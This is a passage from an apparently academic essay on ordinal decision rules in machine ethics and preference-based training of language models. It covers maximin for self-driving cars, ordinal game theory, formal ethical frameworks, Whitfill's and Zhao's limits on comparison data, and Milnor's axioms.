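| Action | Passenger's survival | Each pedestrian's survival | Lowest | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The car slows down and hits the pedestrians. If 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected number of survivors would hardly change.

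The procedure uses only the order of the probabilities, but it needs much more than a ranking of outcomes. Whoever applies it has to estimate every person's chances well enough to tell 0.05 from 0.01, and assume that the same chance of death is equally bad for everyone.

In *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019), the car gives each person a harm score between 0 and 1, based on the speed and angle of impact, the person's size and age, and how much protection they have. It handles the likelihood of a collision separately. Leben considers weighting survival by the years of healthy life a person has left, though he has moral and political reservations about it. One person might have a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 healthy years left, and another a 0.8 chance and 5 years. The first is worse off by survival alone, but multiplying chance by years gives 15 and 4, which makes the second worse off, and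 maximin does not determine which measure to use.

Leben also suggests adding the harm scores to numbers that represent the car's destination, so that harms push the car away from a path while the goal pulls it forward. The sizes of the scores then matter as well as their order, and he accepts that a strong enough goal could outweigh a harm.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes minimising the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below an acceptable level. Setting that level requires detailed data on collision severity, little of which is available outside private databases.

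### Objections to the algorithm

The verdict in the example is hard to accept because the car puts four people in grave danger to spare one person a slightly greater danger. Leben replies that we might favour maximin if we didn't know which of the five we would be, and that any rule a machine follows consistently will have some counterintuitive results.

The first reply depends on how people reason behind the veil. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be any of the five would have about a 24% chance of surviving if the car slowed down and a 79% chance if it swerved. To prefer slowing down, they would have to refuse to treat the five positions as equally likely and be extremely averse to uncertainty. The second reply has some merit, but some rules are more counterintuitive than others, and following this one can mean sacrificing any number of people for a small difference in risk.

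It is also unclear whether a *chance* of survival is the right thing to distribute. Rawls was concerned with *primary goods*, which everyone has reason to want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but people behind the veil who choose between chances of survival are choosing between gambles on that good.

The difference affects the verdict. Suppose the car knew that slowing down would kill all four pedestrians and that swerving would kill only the passenger. Someone dies either way, so leximin compares the second-worst-off person, who dies if the car slows down and lives if it swerves. Under leximin, the car therefore swerves and saves the four. With less information, the car in the example does the opposite because of a difference of four percentage points.

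The car's choice also depends on how it handles ties. If it sets aside only one of the tied figures at a time, as leximin does, it saves the larger group. If it sets aside every figure equal to the lowest, as the blog post's wording suggests, it drops the four deaths from the comparison along with the one. The two actions then tie, and the car chooses at random.

Others have objected that the algorithm penalises people for being careful. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben answers that such dilemmas are so rare that nobody would be safer without a helmet, which deals with the worry about incentives. On unfairness, he replies that the car isn't trying to hit or punish anyone, and that leximin is fair by definition if people would choose it behind the veil. But the careful rider bears the extra risk whatever the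 car's purpose, and the critics dispute whether people would choose leximin.

### The prisoner's dilemma with ranked payoffs

So far, only one agent has had a choice. In a game, each person's outcome also depends on what others decide. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Philosophical Disquisitions gives, two prisoners must each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). If both stay silent, each gets two years, and if both inform, each gets five. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. The payoffs below are ranked from 4 (free) to 1 (ten years), with the first prisoner's payoff listed first.

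| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

For a self-interested player, defecting strictly dominates cooperating, because 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 1. This holds for any probabilities and any recoding of the numbers that preserves their order. Yet if both defect, each is worse off than if both had cooperated.

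Moral rules can recommend something else. A player who *universalises* the choice asks what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same. Only the two outcomes in which the players act alike are then relevant, and 3 is better than 2, so the player cooperates. This rule also needs only the ranking, but if the other player doesn't cooperate, the player who universalises gets the worst outcome.

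Maximin across persons also favours mutual cooperation. The worst-off prisoner gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 if only one defects. But this assumes the two prisoners' ranks are on a common scale. If the first prisoner were so ill that even freedom would leave him worse off than the second would be after ten years in jail, the second prisoner's payoffs would be 8, 7, 6 and 5 on a common scale. The first prisoner would then always be the worst-off, so maximin would favour the outcome in which he alone defects.

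The players' rankings do not determine which outcome has the largest total value, even when both players' values are on a common scale. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each player, from best to worst, mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and one-sided defection has a total of 5. If the best outcome is worth 10 instead, one-sided defection has a total of 11 and mutual cooperation still has 6. One-sided defection has the larger total whenever the gap in value between the best and second-best outcomes is larger than the gap between the second-best and worst.

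Maximin across *states* leads to the opposite choice from maximin across *persons*. A self-interested player who treats the other player's choice as an unknown state defects, because the worst result of defecting is 2 and the worst result of cooperating is 1. A machine that deals with other agents therefore needs to be told whether to apply maximin across states or across persons.

Each player also controls only one of the two choices. Suppose both care only about whoever ends up worse off, and their ranks can be compared with each other. If the other player cooperates, the worse-off player gets 3 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. If the other player defects, the worse-off player gets 1 if you cooperate and 2 if you defect. Each should therefore do whatever the other does, so even two players with the same moral aim have to predict each other.

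### Predicting players from their rankings

Standard game theory assumes that players assign probabilities to what others will do. Guarino and Ziegler study players who know only how everyone ranks the outcomes and who, instead of probabilities, have a set of actions they think the others might take. They compare three ways such a player might choose. An optimist uses maximax on that set, a pessimist uses maximin, and a third type of player avoids any action that another action weakly dominates on the set.

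Players may also reason about each other. Under *common optimism*, everyone is an optimist, everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. To find what the players might do, we keep each action that an optimist could choose for some set of the other players' actions. We repeat this step using only the remaining actions until we can eliminate no more. The procedure for *common pessimism* is the same, except that players use maximin. For the third type of player, we repeatedly eliminate actions by Börgers's test.

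The predictions can differ considerably, as they do in this game, constructed here for comparison. Two robots from different companies arrive at a building. The first can dig on the left or right with heavy tools, dig on the left with light tools, or put up props. The second can only dig on the left or right. The entries are the first robot's rankings of the outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

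| First robot's action | Second digs left | Second digs right |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tools, left | 8 | 1 |
| Heavy tools, right | 2 | 7 |
| Props | 4 | 5 |
| Light tools, left | 6 | 3 |

The second robot prefers to dig on the left if the first uses heavy tools anywhere, and on the right otherwise.

An optimistic first robot would use heavy tools on one side or the other, because these give the best result against each of the second robot's actions. If the second robot expects heavy tools, it digs on the left. The first robot, expecting this, uses heavy tools on the left, so common optimism predicts a single pair of actions.

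A pessimist who thinks the second robot could dig on either side puts up the props, because the worst outcome with props is 4. The second robot may therefore expect props and dig on the right, so common pessimism excludes the light tools in the first round and nothing after that. Börgers's test doesn't exclude the light tools, because no other single action is better whichever side the second robot digs on.

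Guarino and Ziegler prove that every action consistent with common optimism is also consistent with common pessimism and survives repeated elimination by Börgers's test. An optimist who thinks the others might take any of several actions behaves like someone certain they will take the most favourable one. When a player is certain of what the others will do, a pessimist also chooses a best reply, and so does a player who avoids dominated actions.

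If no player is ever indifferent between two of their own actions given what the others do, as in the robots' game, every prediction of common pessimism is also a prediction of Börgers's test. This need not hold when there are ties. For example, if a patient has one of two infections, each treatable by a different drug, doing nothing fails Börgers's test. But a pessimist who considers both infections possible ranks doing nothing equal to giving either drug, since all three choices could leave the patient ill. If another player chose the infection, pessimism could therefore keep an action that Börgers's test removes, whereas in the robots' game pessimism removes an action that the test keeps.

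Pessimism also differs from a very strong aversion to risk. Suppose each step up the first robot's ranking is worth a third as much as the step below it, and the robot is about 96% sure that the second will dig on the left. Light tools then have the highest expected utility. However much more risk-averse we make the robot, some probabilities still justify light tools. A pessimist ignores how likely each side is and never chooses light tools. Guarino and Ziegler use this difference to explain a sudden change at the limit of infinite risk aversion that Weinstein had hinted at.

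Optimism can also lead players to do badly. In the *battle of the sexes*, two people want to spend the evening together, but each has a different favourite place. An optimist goes to her own favourite if she thinks the other might come, and goes to his only if she is certain that he won't come to hers. If both give in and miss each other, each was certain of something false. Guarino and Ziegler allow such mistakes. An earlier model of wishful thinking by the economist Muhamet Yildiz excludes this outcome because it relies on knowledge, which cannot be false. Yildiz's model also makes no prediction in some games, whereas common optimism always leaves each player at least one possible action.

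The two players who care about whoever ends up worse off would both cooperate if they were optimists and each thought the other might cooperate. Pessimists who considered both choices possible would be indifferent, because cooperating and defecting can each leave someone with the worst payoff. Leximin would break the tie in favour of cooperating, because the better result of cooperating is 3 and the better result of defecting is 2. But all three of Guarino and Ziegler's procedures keep both actions, because defecting is the best reply for a player who is certain the other will defect.

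According to Guarino and Ziegler, an experiment by Brunner and colleagues (2021) found that players followed maximax and maximin more often than they played a *Nash equilibrium*, in which everyone's action is a best reply to everyone else's. The researchers assumed that players considered all of their opponents' actions possible, and did not examine whether players expected each other to be optimists or pessimists. The result is therefore some evidence that people use maximax and maximin in games, but it doesn't test the predictions of common optimism or common pessimism.

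## Machines programmed with moral rankings or trained on comparisons

Programmers can write moral rules for a machine, as Leben did for self-driving cars, or train it on people's judgments, as developers do with language models. Either way, the machine may have only a ranking of outcomes, which leaves some of the same gaps as in the rescue robot's case, even when the machine has all the probabilities it needs.

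### Three ethical frameworks and two dilemmas

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) translates three ethical frameworks into formal rules and applies them to the same dilemmas. Each framework classifies a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. The paper assumes that the machine knows every effect of each decision, so the rules do not use probabilities.

The utilitarian framework compares two decisions and accepts one only if its good effects are better and its bad effects less bad than the other's. The deontological framework accepts any decision that is good or neutral in itself, whatever its effects. The *doctrine of double effect*, a traditional principle for actions that do both good and harm, requires that the decision be good or neutral in itself, that the harm not be the means to the good, and that the harm be proportionate to the good.

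In one dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the machine could stop it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. In the other, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would protect the civilians but destroy the drone, or carry on and protect the factory.

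| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Block the missile | Undetermined, or acceptable if lives outrank goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Continue the mission | Undetermined, or unacceptable if lives outrank goods | Acceptable | Depends on how sets of effects compare |

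The doctrine of double effect leaves the machine no acceptable option in the trolley case. Pushing the man is bad in itself and uses his death as a means. Doing nothing spares one life but allows five deaths, which is disproportionate. The doctrine also forbids the drone to block the missile, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues doubt that a machine should refuse to sacrifice itself for a human life.

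The utilitarian framework gives no verdict in the drone case until someone ranks human lives against goods. The resulting verdict is crude, because any harm to people, however slight, then outweighs any loss of goods, however large. Bonnemains and colleagues concede that this could lead to questionable conclusions.

Ranking single effects also leaves open how to compare several effects at once. Suppose that pushing the man would make the machine a murderer, and that the designers rank avoiding this above saving the five, and saving the five above saving the man. Pushing saves the five. Doing nothing saves the man and avoids murder. Bonnemains and colleagues consider two ways to compare such sets:

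- One set is better if each of its members beats some member of the other set. Saving the five beats saving the man, so pushing has the better good effects.
- One set is better if, for each member of the other set, it has a member that beats it. Avoiding murder beats saving the five, so doing nothing has the better good effects.

The same ranking therefore supports opposite conclusions. If the designers also rank becoming a murderer as worse than the five deaths, the comparison of bad effects reverses under each method, and the utilitarian framework gives no verdict under either.

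The drone example raises a similar problem. Bonnemains and colleagues treat harm to the civilians as proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Continuing the mission passes if each harm only has to be proportionate to some benefit, but fails if each benefit needs a harm proportionate to it, because saving the drone is one of the benefits. Under this second test, an extra benefit can make a decision unacceptable, which is hard to defend.

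### Criticism in hindsight

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) deal with uncertain effects by programming a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each way things could turn out, the machine checks whether, in hindsight, someone could fairly criticise it for not having chosen differently.

Each possible course of events after an action is a *branch*. The machine compares every branch of each action with every branch of the others. One branch defeats another if it turns out better and its action had at least as high an expected utility beforehand. For a moral rule, one branch defeats another if it keeps the rule, the other breaks it, and the other's action was at least as likely to break it. The machine picks an action with no defeated branches or, if there is none, the action whose undefeated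 branches have the highest total probability.

In the test case, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before an exam. The system knows from borrowing records that all the other students took out the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it, and using it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. The student's overall chance of passing is then 54%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students discover that the system used their records.

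| What the system takes into account | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | Recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | Don't recommend |
| Avoiding discovery matters immeasurably more than passing | Don't recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids using the records | Don't recommend |

In the last case, recommending breaks the rule in every branch, so it always loses. Not recommending also loses in the branches where the student fails, but its 30% chance of a pass is enough to make it the winning option.

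The procedure still needs cardinal values. If discovery is worth −2 instead of −5, the four combinations of passing or failing, with or without discovery, keep the same order, but the system recommends the book at −2 and not at −5. The verdict changes at −4.8, where the two actions have the same expected utility. If all the values are on one scale, the procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility, because every criticism of that action can be answered, and any action with a lower expected utility has at least one branch that can't be defended.

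Kolker and colleagues offer *utility classes* for cases where no common scale seems right. Anything in a higher class matters immeasurably more than anything in a lower one. This needs less information than a full set of numbers but, as Kolker and colleagues acknowledge, even the smallest chance of something in a higher class outweighs anything in a lower one. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, the machine would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

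Designers without exact probabilities can use words instead. The system translates them into ranges using the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent's scale, in which "almost certain" means 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" means 75%, give or take 12. But an agent in complete doubt about the states cannot choose a word either, so it has no answer to the second question. If the rescue robot used only the first question, the only undefeated branch in its table would be the one in which the east wall leads to outcome 9. Hansson's careful procedure would then give the same answer as maximax.

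### How common ordinal designs are

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, survey programs that make moral decisions. They list 32 works that start from an ethical theory or a set of rules. Of these, 25 use logic, five use numerical utilities and two use other methods. Because the works are grouped by technique rather than by the information the technique needs, these counts do not show how many designs rely only on a ranking.

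Some machines clearly use only a ranking. One system from 2023 orders an agent's values by importance and compares plans on the most important value first. Another, for unmanned aircraft, ranks rules about what the aircraft must avoid hitting. But a program written in logic can also count deaths, and one that uses numbers may need only their order. For example, one robot rates the danger to a person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and takes the least dangerous action, so replacing its ratings with other numbers in the same order would not change its choice. A home robot in the survey scores each action from −5 to 5 on each of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and adds up the scores, so replacing them in the same way could change its choice.

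Zhong and colleagues also found that nearly half of the works that start from a theory or rules include no evaluation. There is therefore little evidence about how ordinal designs perform compared with numerical ones.

### Trading one prompt against another

Developers usually train language models on comparisons by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Direct preference optimisation* trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

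Each comparison ranks answers to a single prompt, but training changes answers to many prompts at once.

| | Question about a drug dose | Request for a wedding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Correct dose | Clumsy speech |
| Model 2 | Dangerous dose | Polished speech |

If the correct dose is 10 units better than the dangerous one, and the polished speech is 1 unit better than the clumsy one, Model 1 is better by 9 units. Suppose another developer's users are pharmacists, who would spot the dangerous dose at once. For this developer, the correct dose is only 1 unit better and the polished speech is 3 units better, so Model 2 is better by 2 units. Both developers prefer the correct dose and the polished speech, so they supply the same comparisons. Any algorithm that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them.

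This is how Whitfill proves that comparisons cannot reliably identify the best model. They leave out how much better one answer is than another, and more data of the same kind would not supply it. Adding probabilities would not help either, because the proof works even if both developers know that the two prompts come up equally often.

In the terms used for the robot, each model is an action, each prompt a state and each answer an outcome. The comparisons rank outcomes only within each state, which is less information than the robot's designers provided. A single ranking of all four answers could sometimes determine which model is better. If the dangerous dose ranks lowest and the correct dose highest, with both speeches in between, the step between the doses contains the step between the speeches, so Model 1 is better. But if the order from worst to best is clumsy speech, dangerous dose,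 polished speech and correct dose, neither step contains the other, and the ranking doesn't determine which model is better.

Developers could also ask people which of two whole models they prefer. People would still only be ranking options, but they would have to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. The practical difficulty, as Whitfill notes, is that a person might need weeks to decide.

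Training makes these trade-offs even if nobody has decided how. Whitfill tracked 100 test examples while training a model by direct preference optimisation. The average loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill addresses this by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than simple comparisons. Whitfill then changed direct preference optimisation so that the model learns to match the amounts instead of only the direction of each preference.

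The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, so people could say which they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and training on comparisons did so 83% of the time. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

Two further experiments trained a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one, another AI model supplied the true values of the answers, and training on amounts gave a 50% higher average value. The other used the human judgments.

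| Test with human judgments | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by what people would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was only slightly more accurate overall, but it did better where people cared more and worse on style. One would expect this if the amounts carry information about importance. However, the improvements are small, and both models lost to GPT-4 almost every time.

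Using money also requires assumptions. Nobody had to pay, and the method treats five dollars as worth exactly five times as much as one. To make different people's amounts comparable, Whitfill divides each person's figures by their standard deviation, much as variance voting does with moral theories. As a result, someone who cares intensely about every answer counts no more than someone who barely cares about any.

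### Unlimited comparisons without errors

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on comparisons can fail even with unlimited, error-free comparisons and unlimited computing power.

Zhao and colleagues treat a language model as having a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or checking its work and backtracking. Further training teaches the model which strategy to use for which query. The model cannot tell all queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. They compare this to an election in which the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. In the following example of the kind they describe, a model must use one strategy for three queries.

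| Strategy | Value on query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Borda points | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Creative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The careful strategy has the highest total value but is not the best on any query. The Borda rule, used earlier to combine moral theories, selects the direct strategy. If the careful strategy's value on query 3 were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the comparisons would be the same, but its total would be 1.9 and the direct strategy would have the highest total.

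Standard reward models implicitly rank answers by the Borda rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when developers fit a reward to each answer in the usual way, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank answers by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. The result is exact if the true choice frequencies are known and the reward model can assign any reward to each answer.

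Reward models can therefore be sensitive to near-duplicates, as the Borda rule was to the worn blades in the robot example. This matters more for language models than for most elections because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect the rewards.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no other way of using the comparisons avoids the problem they describe. For any language model and training method, there are values for which the trained model does worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof assumes that there are far more queries than the model can tell apart.

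An example election shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and 1,000 queries in ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. In one group, the high-stakes one, the favourite is worth 1 on each query and the other strategies are worth almost nothing. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the ranking. The high-stakes group's favourite has a total value of about 109, compared with about 9 for any other strategy. The comparisons don't show which group has the high stakes. Even if the model chooses at random among the ten favourites, its expected total is only about 19.

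Like Whitfill's result, this one arises because rankings omit differences in value, and it holds even if the trainer knows exactly how often each query occurs. It also depends on having to make trade-offs between queries. If the model could recognise every query and use the best strategy for each, the rankings would be enough.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that this limitation has affected how models learn to reason. For each of 50 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, they picked two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. An AI model standing in for a human judge chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. That choice is reasonable for any single question, since the backtracking was unnecessary. But a model that learns never to backtrack will fail on problems that require it.

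A little cardinal information helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that limits the loss to a constant factor for any number of strategies, using a number of cardinal questions that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. People could answer these questions by flagging especially bad answers or saying how strong a preference is.

### Reading strength from how often people choose

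Defenders of comparison data can reply that people's choices are not perfectly consistent, and that the inconsistencies reveal how strong their preferences are. If people prefer one answer 99% of the time and another only 55% of the time, the first advantage is probably bigger. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which underlies standard reward models, makes this exact. If answer y is better than answer z by d units, people choose y with probability

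1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 1 unit corresponds to choosing the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 units to 95%. If the model is correct and developers know the frequencies, they can work out every gap and make the trade-offs between prompts.

The result depends heavily on the formula. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt and Model 2 gives the better answer to two others. The gaps below are calculated from the same choice frequencies, first with the Bradley–Terry formula and then with a normal curve, another standard assumption.

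| | How often people choose the better answer | Gap under Bradley–Terry | Gap under a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's advantage on prompt 1 | 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| Model 2's advantage on prompt 2 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Model 2's advantage on prompt 3 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Better model overall | | Model 1 | Model 2 |

Model 2's advantages total 2.77 under Bradley–Terry, less than 2.94, but 1.68 under the normal curve, more than 1.64. Both formulas rank the gaps in the same order. The frequencies alone can at best provide that ranking, so the sizes of the gaps depend on the formula.

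How often people prefer one answer to another may not show which differences between answers matter more. Whitfill points out that almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are nearly the same because both differences are easy to see, although the second matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so developers must estimate the frequency from other pairs.

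Whitfill's payment data also count against the usual formula. Under Bradley–Terry, the amounts should follow a logistic distribution, but they had a sharper peak and thinner tails. A model trained on amounts also predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because only the first model had learned from amounts, but it still shows that the comparisons lacked some of the information in the amounts.

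Zhao and colleagues add that some kinds of noise in people's choices reveal only the ratio between the answers' values. In another version of Bradley–Terry, people choose each answer with a probability proportional to its value. They then choose the better answer 75% of the time whether the two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.009 and 0.003, so the frequencies cannot show which query has more at stake. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this version the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

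The reply therefore works if developers have good evidence for a particular formula and the noise reflects importance. Without that evidence, they are making an assumption about errors instead of one about values.

### When people disagree

In practice, the comparisons come from many people, who may want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average value can be lost as a result. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any option could achieve to the average value of the option the method selects.

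Noise in people's choices can help here. Suppose 70% of people value answer X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 30% value Y at 1 and X at 0. Y has an average value of 0.30 and X only 0.14. Without noise, everyone chooses the answer they prefer, so X wins with 70%. X would still win if its supporters valued it at 0.01 or any smaller positive amount, so there is no limit to how many times higher Y's average value could be.

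Suppose people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, where β multiplies the gap in value before it enters the formula, so a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, people with a full unit at stake choose correctly 99% of the time, but X's lukewarm supporters do so only 73% of the time, and X's share falls to 51%. If they valued X at only 0.01, they would choose almost at random, and Y would win easily. The noise therefore limits how bad a winning answer can be.

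Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, calculate the limit for large groups whose values lie between 0 and 1. Under the Borda rule, the distortion is at most

β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many options there are. This is about 2.2 for β = 1, 5.1 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 10. Gölz and colleagues had shown that the bound for Borda grows at most with the square of β, and that a rule which chooses at random with carefully set probabilities can halve Alipour and Goyal's figure. No other randomised rule that meets a standard voting condition has a better guarantee.

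The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, and when they never make mistakes, the Borda rule's distortion has no bound. This supports the view that errors can contain information about strength of preference. But even with a correct Bradley–Terry model, some loss remains because the overall frequency mixes people with weak and strong preferences. In the example with β = 5, X wins even though its average value is less than half of Y's.

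### Other ways to use a ranking

Some developers collect graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better". They then have to decide whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces such choices with *ordinal regression*, a statistical method for ordered categories. On new data, the predicted strength was within one level of the actual strength about 85% of the time. Graded comparisons give developers a rough ranking of the gaps between answers, as well as a ranking of the answers. But, as with the three patients sharing a treatment, the ranking of gaps may not settle whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones.

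*GOPO* (2026) instead trains the language model only on the ranks of its rewards, on the grounds that comparisons give no reason to trust the rewards' sizes. This avoids relying on arbitrary gaps between the rewards for answers to the same prompt, but the ranks contain no information about the relative importance of different prompts.

Comparisons can be enough when there is no trade-off to make. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how much training can improve a model that picks one answer from those suitable for a prompt. They assume that the answers' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution, and prove that the average improvement is at most

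σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the values, K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point, p is the share of answers suitable for a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. When K is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40%.

The limit is the same whether the comparisons are error-free or have Bradley–Terry noise, and Aouad and colleagues show that suitable methods can come within a constant factor of it. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which used a large AI model in place of human judges, the predicted relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

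This does not contradict the impossibility results. Picking the best answer to each prompt requires only a ranking of the answers. The size of the improvement comes from the assumed distribution, under which the best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A different distribution with the same ranking could make the improvement much larger or almost zero.

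## Choosing between rules that conflict

The rescue robot has three possible actions, and a different rule selects each one. Maximin selects waiting (A), maximax selects the east wall (B), and the Borda rule, with the states as voters, selects the west wall (C). None of these verdicts changes if the outcomes are recoded in a way that preserves their order. The designers have to choose a rule for a reason that doesn't already assume which action is right.

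### Milnor's axioms

One way to compare rules is by the general requirements, or *axioms*, that each meets. The mathematician John Milnor compared four rules this way in *Games Against Nature* (1951, published in full in 1954): treating the states as equally likely, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret.

| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it | Is a ranking enough to state it? |
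|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all actions completely and transitively | None | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels of actions and states make no difference | None | Yes |
| Strong domination | An action that is better in every state ranks higher | None | Yes |
| Row adjunction | A new action doesn't change how the old ones rank | Minimax regret | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | The same, but only for new actions that an old one weakly dominates | None | Yes |
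| Column duplication | Listing a state twice makes no difference | Equal probabilities | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every action's value in one state makes no difference | Maximin, Hurwicz | No |
| Linearity | Changing the zero or the unit of all the values makes no difference | None | No |
| Convexity | If two actions tie, a coin toss between them is at least as good | Hurwicz, unless α = 0 | No |
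| Continuity | A preference that holds as values approach a limit doesn't reverse at the limit | None | No |

Two of these failures appeared in earlier examples. Assigning equal probabilities gave a different verdict when the designers listed the gas pipe separately, and the choice between A and B under minimax regret changed when rubble blocked the west wall.

A bonus that the robot cannot affect shows maximin's failure most clearly. Suppose another crew is searching a second building and will save many people there if the state is s1, whatever the robot does. If the ranks are used as values, this might add 100 to every action's value in s1. The worst outcomes of A, B and C are then worth 4, 2 and 7, so maximin switches from waiting to going through the west wall. It seems odd that another crew's success should change the robot's choice. A defender can reply that maximin guards against the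 worst overall result, which no longer occurs in s1.

The Hurwicz rule has the same problem and also violates convexity. Suppose two actions have the values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in three states. Each scores α, but a coin toss between them has expected values of (½, ½, 0) and scores only α/2. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss below both actions, even though the toss can only lead to one of these two equally ranked actions.

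### Why no rule satisfies all ten

Six of the axioms are enough for a contradiction. Start with two states and the actions (4, 1) and (0, 3).

1. By symmetry, (3, 0) ties with (0, 3). By strong domination, (4, 1) ranks above (3, 0). By ordering and row adjunction, (4, 1) therefore ranks above (0, 3), whether or not (3, 0) is available.
2. By column duplication, we can list the second state twice, so (4, 1, 1) ranks above (0, 3, 3).
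3. By column linearity, we can subtract 1 from both actions in the second state and add 1 to both in the third, so (4, 0, 2) ranks above (0, 2, 4).
4. Now add the action (2, 4, 0). Relabelling the states turns each of the three actions into the next, so a preference between any two would lead to a cycle. All three must tie, and by row adjunction (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 4) still tie when we remove the third action. This contradicts step 3.

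Each of Milnor's rules avoids the contradiction because it violates one of the steps. Assigning equal probabilities to the states ranks (4, 1) above (0, 3) but makes (4, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 3) tie. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate step 3. Minimax regret ranks (4, 0, 2) above (0, 2, 4) when they are the only two actions, but they tie once the third action is added.

### What the axioms leave for an agent with only a ranking

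The designers cannot use every axiom in Milnor's table, because they have only a ranking of outcomes. Linearity, column linearity and convexity involve rescaling, adding or averaging values. Continuity requires some notion of when two values are close, and it rules nothing out for a fixed list of nine outcomes.

Dropping column linearity removes the contradiction. Its nearest ordinal substitute, ordinal invariance, leads to likely dominance and its cycles. But an agent with only a ranking should also replace linearity with the stronger requirement that no order-preserving recoding may change the verdict. Of Milnor's rules, only maximin and maximax, the two extremes of the Hurwicz rule, meet this requirement, and both satisfy all six axioms that need only a ranking.

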